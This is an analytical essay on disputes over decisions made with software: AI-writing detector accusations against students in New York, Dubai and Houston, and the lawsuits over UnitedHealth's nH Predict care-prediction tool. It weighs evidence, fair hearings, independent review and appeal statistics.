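A Turnitin score of 100% means the software classed all of the text it assessed as AI-generated, not that the chance of AI use is 100%. Newsday reports that Turnitin advertises an accuracy of 96% or more, depending on the text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and a detector correctly classifies 96% of each kind. It would flag 96 AI-written essays and 36 human ones, so a flagged essay would have a 73% chance of being AI-written.

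Adelphi's code of conduct required a finding to be more likely than not, and a 73% chance that the essay was AI-written would meet that standard if there were no other evidence. But if a second detector were equally accurate, made unrelated mistakes and classed the essay as human-written, the chance would fall back to 10%. Real detectors vary in accuracy and may share weaknesses, so the results Newby submitted did not prove his innocence. A reviewer would also need to know whether his family had tried any other detectors. Still, the example shows that ignoring contrary results can change a decision.

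### Grounds that do not depend on a detector

A student in Dubai also argued that detectors were unreliable, but he lost. Gulf News' *Expert finds fabricated legal rulings and false references in master's thesis* reports that he was studying international dispute resolution law when his university accused him of submitting a thesis that wasn't his own work. An investigator from Birmingham Law School concluded in February 2024 that he had generated parts of it with AI and copied other material without proper acknowledgement. The university dismissed him and rejected his internal appeal.

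He sued for reinstatement, the chance to finish his degree and 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000). He lost at first instance, and the Court of Appeal then appointed an expert, who found false or inaccurate legal references and citations of rulings that did not exist. On 29 October 2026, Dubai's highest court for such cases, the Court of Cassation, upheld the dismissal. It held that doubts about AI detectors did not invalidate the other evidence of misconduct. It also rejected his argument that the expert should not have checked the references.

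A false reference is much better evidence than a detector score because both sides can check it. If a panel cannot find a judgment cited in a thesis, the student can answer the charge by producing it. He has no comparable way to prove that he wrote a paragraph himself, although drafts and notes would help. An invented ruling is also a serious fault in a law thesis, whether a chatbot or the student made it up.

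It is unclear whether the university knew about the false references when it dismissed the student. If it did not, then under Gardner's condition, the university could not present them as its reasons for the dismissal. It could still defend its original decision by citing the copied material.

Courts can reach different results in these cases partly because they review different things. The Dubai courts obtained new evidence about the thesis and asked whether it supported the penalty. Marber reviewed how Adelphi had handled the accusation and did not order a new examination of the essay. An expert's findings, whether for or against Newby, would not have shown that Adelphi gave him a fair hearing in 2024.

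Universities can also correct such decisions themselves. FOX 26 Houston's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* describes how Mark Pieterson, a business student at the University of Houston-Downtown, challenged an F in music appreciation. His professor gave him the grade, saying he had copied and pasted AI-generated text into several journal entries and discussion posts. Pieterson appealed to the professor, then to the head of department, and lost both times. A committee of four deans then ruled in his favour because of concerns about the "reliability and consistency" of the evidence.

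The report rests largely on Pieterson's own account. It does not identify the evidence, so it is unclear whether a detector was involved, and it does not give his new grade. Pieterson also had to begin with the person who had accused him, which is a reasonable first step because a professor can correct an obvious mistake quickly. But unlike Newby, he could then appeal to people who had not made the original decision and had the power to reverse it. A law firm's summary of the Newby case, LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), advises private schools to assign appeals to someone who was not involved in the first decision.

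### Who decides when an insurer stops paying

The most prominent health case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that his Medicare Advantage plan covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

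His estate and other patients or their representatives are suing UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages this kind of care. They want to represent everyone the company denied benefits because of nH Predict. No court has decided whether their main allegations are true.

| Question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's account | Position in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is nH Predict for? | Setting how much care the plan will cover | Planning a patient's care and discharge | UnitedHealth must disclose how the tool works |
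| Who refuses coverage? | The software, in place of physicians | Only physicians, without relying on the tool | Undecided |
| Do appeals work? | New refusals follow successful appeals, and the company pays late-stage claims to avoid a final ruling | Denies the allegation | The judge assumed it was true so that he could decide whether the case should continue |
| Were the refusals medically correct? | No | Physicians applied Medicare's criteria to each patient | Largely outside the remaining claims |

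In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed only the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, so the case is narrower than many reports suggest. The plaintiffs' insurance documents stated that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about their care, so a court can consider whether the company kept that promise without deciding what care Medicare should cover.

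The case could therefore end without anybody finding out whether Lokken needed more rehabilitation. The plaintiffs might lose on this point if physicians made every refusal themselves but judged badly, and might win if software made the refusals, even if all of them were medically sound. The plaintiffs also allege that the company broke a promise to give accurate written reasons. UnitedHealth replies that they have not identified the provision they rely on, but acknowledges that the policies promise a written explanation of a refusal.

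UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of its review process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether the care is medically necessary, one of about 122 physicians reviews the case. Coordinators use nH Predict to prepare for a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether she still needs to be in the facility.

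This last use lets software influence a decision even if the person making it never sees the output. Suppose the tool predicts a stay of 16 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 15. The physician reads the notes, concludes that the patient can go home, and refuses further payment. She can truthfully say she based the refusal on the notes, but without the prediction the review might have taken place on day 20, and the plan would have paid for five more days. The plan would have to mention the tool to explain why payment stopped when it did. The refusal might still be justified if the patient no longer needed skilled care.

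Pressure on staff could have a similar effect. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents included a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projections. On a 16-day stay, 1% is less than four hours, though the target may have applied to an average across many patients. If the report is right, coordinators would have had a reason unrelated to any patient's recovery to question long stays.

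The plaintiffs may soon learn more about both points. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents about the tool's purpose, use and oversight, its projected savings, and the evaluation and discipline of care coordinators. The company does not have to disclose the source code, data or medical guidelines behind the tool. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise is a good reason to ask for documents, but doesn't by itself show that the tool caused the refusals, since other practices could have changed at the same time.

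The case is still far from trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) identifies it as the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. UnitedHealth wants to use it against the plaintiffs' argument that they overpaid for insurance because they did not get the promised review. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied liability and objected to treating the case as a class action.

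In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class and set a target of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. These dates may have changed, because in September she asked both sides to propose extensions.

Even if the plaintiffs win, compensation for overpaid premiums would not give anyone the reviewed decision that the policy promised, and patients who have died can no longer receive one.

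Humana faces a similar class action over nH Predict, and Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports an allegation that PxDx let Cigna's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, doctors formally made the decisions, but nobody could have considered each patient's circumstances in a second. The U.S. District Court's *Minute Order* (2026) in the Cigna case sets a schedule for arguments over class certification that runs into February 2027.

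Malpractice law offers even less guidance, because no published ruling yet appears to have decided whether a doctor was negligent to follow or reject an AI system's advice. Mock-juror experiments remain the closest evidence. Such rulings may be slow to appear because many malpractice claims settle and many clinical notes do not mention AI. A patient who does not know that software recommended her treatment cannot easily claim that her doctor was wrong to follow that recommendation.

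### What counted as a good enough answer

The six disputes below involve different laws and standards of proof, and some never reached a court. They are still useful to compare because the same four questions keep coming up.

| Dispute | Could the person check the evidence? | Were there grounds apart from the software? | Was there a real hearing? | Could an independent reviewer change the result? |
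|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston teachers | No | Not for the score itself | Doubtful, since nobody could check the score | Not in practice |
| England's exam grades | Partly | Teachers' rankings and proposed grades | Not on the quality of a student's work | Only on limited grounds |
| Newby | Partly | The professor's judgement | No | No |
| Dubai thesis | Yes, for the references | Copied text and false references | The courts considered his objections | Yes, through the courts |
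| Houston-Downtown | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, before the deans | Yes |
| nH Predict | Disputed | Medical notes, according to UnitedHealth | Disputed | Disputed |

People seem to need to know more about the software when more of the decision depends on it. A Houston teacher needed to be able to verify her score because the district had no other support for it, but the Dubai student didn't need to know how a detector worked to answer the charge that his references were false. By the same principle, a university that cannot explain a detector's errors should find evidence that both sides can examine before it punishes anyone.

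But those grounds must be independent of the detector's score. A professor who sees a 100% score and then decides that the essay sounds artificial may have been influenced by the score. His judgement is better evidence if he recorded it before running the detector, or if a colleague who had not seen the score picked out the same passages.

Reviewers also cared about how decision-makers answered the reply. Newby gave Lacombe specific contrary evidence, and a good answer would have explained why it did not change the result. Saying that the two detectors had high error rates on this kind of text might have been enough, if true. Stating that the original evidence met the university's standards did not address the objection. The doctor would make the same mistake by telling a patient who points out an old kidney result that the treatment software is accurate.

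A fair procedure can still produce a wrong result. Four deans can be wrong about an essay, and a careful physician can send a patient home too soon. An independent reviewer mainly provides a second chance to notice a mistake. She adds less if she sees only the first decider's summary, because she may repeat the mistake.

### Which decisions people challenge

People who go to court are not typical of the people a decision affects. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs, although the only immediate penalty was a workshop. They sued because a second finding could have led to expulsion. Most students would probably attend the workshop, whether or not they had used AI, and their cases would never appear in a law report.

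Insurance appeals show how large this problem can be. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 Medicare Advantage organizations in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the organizations reversed 95% of the appealed refusals, or about 17% of all refusals.

Patients with stronger cases may be more likely to appeal, so the 95% reversal rate may not hold for all refusals. The share of all refusals that were mistaken could be anywhere from 17%, if all 820 refusals that were not appealed would have been upheld, to 99%, if all of them would have been reversed. A reversal may also reflect new medical records that the first reviewer never had.

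The American Hospital Association reports that plans reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials that were appealed. This figure covers requests for prior authorization and does not measure the accuracy of nH Predict. UnitedHealth says that its physicians never relied on the tool to deny such requests and that coordinators stopped using it for them in May 2023.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is also based only on refusals that patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces it to the plaintiffs' complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, leaving 99,800 refusals that nobody had tested on appeal.

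Settlements and publicity further distort what is known about these decisions. The Houston district settled before a trial could establish how reliable its scores were. A student who gets an F overturned is more newsworthy than one whose appeal fails, and more likely to talk to a reporter. Court cases can show which faults are serious enough to undo a decision, but not how common those faults are. An insurer or university could find out by asking independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of its decisions, including unchallenged ones.
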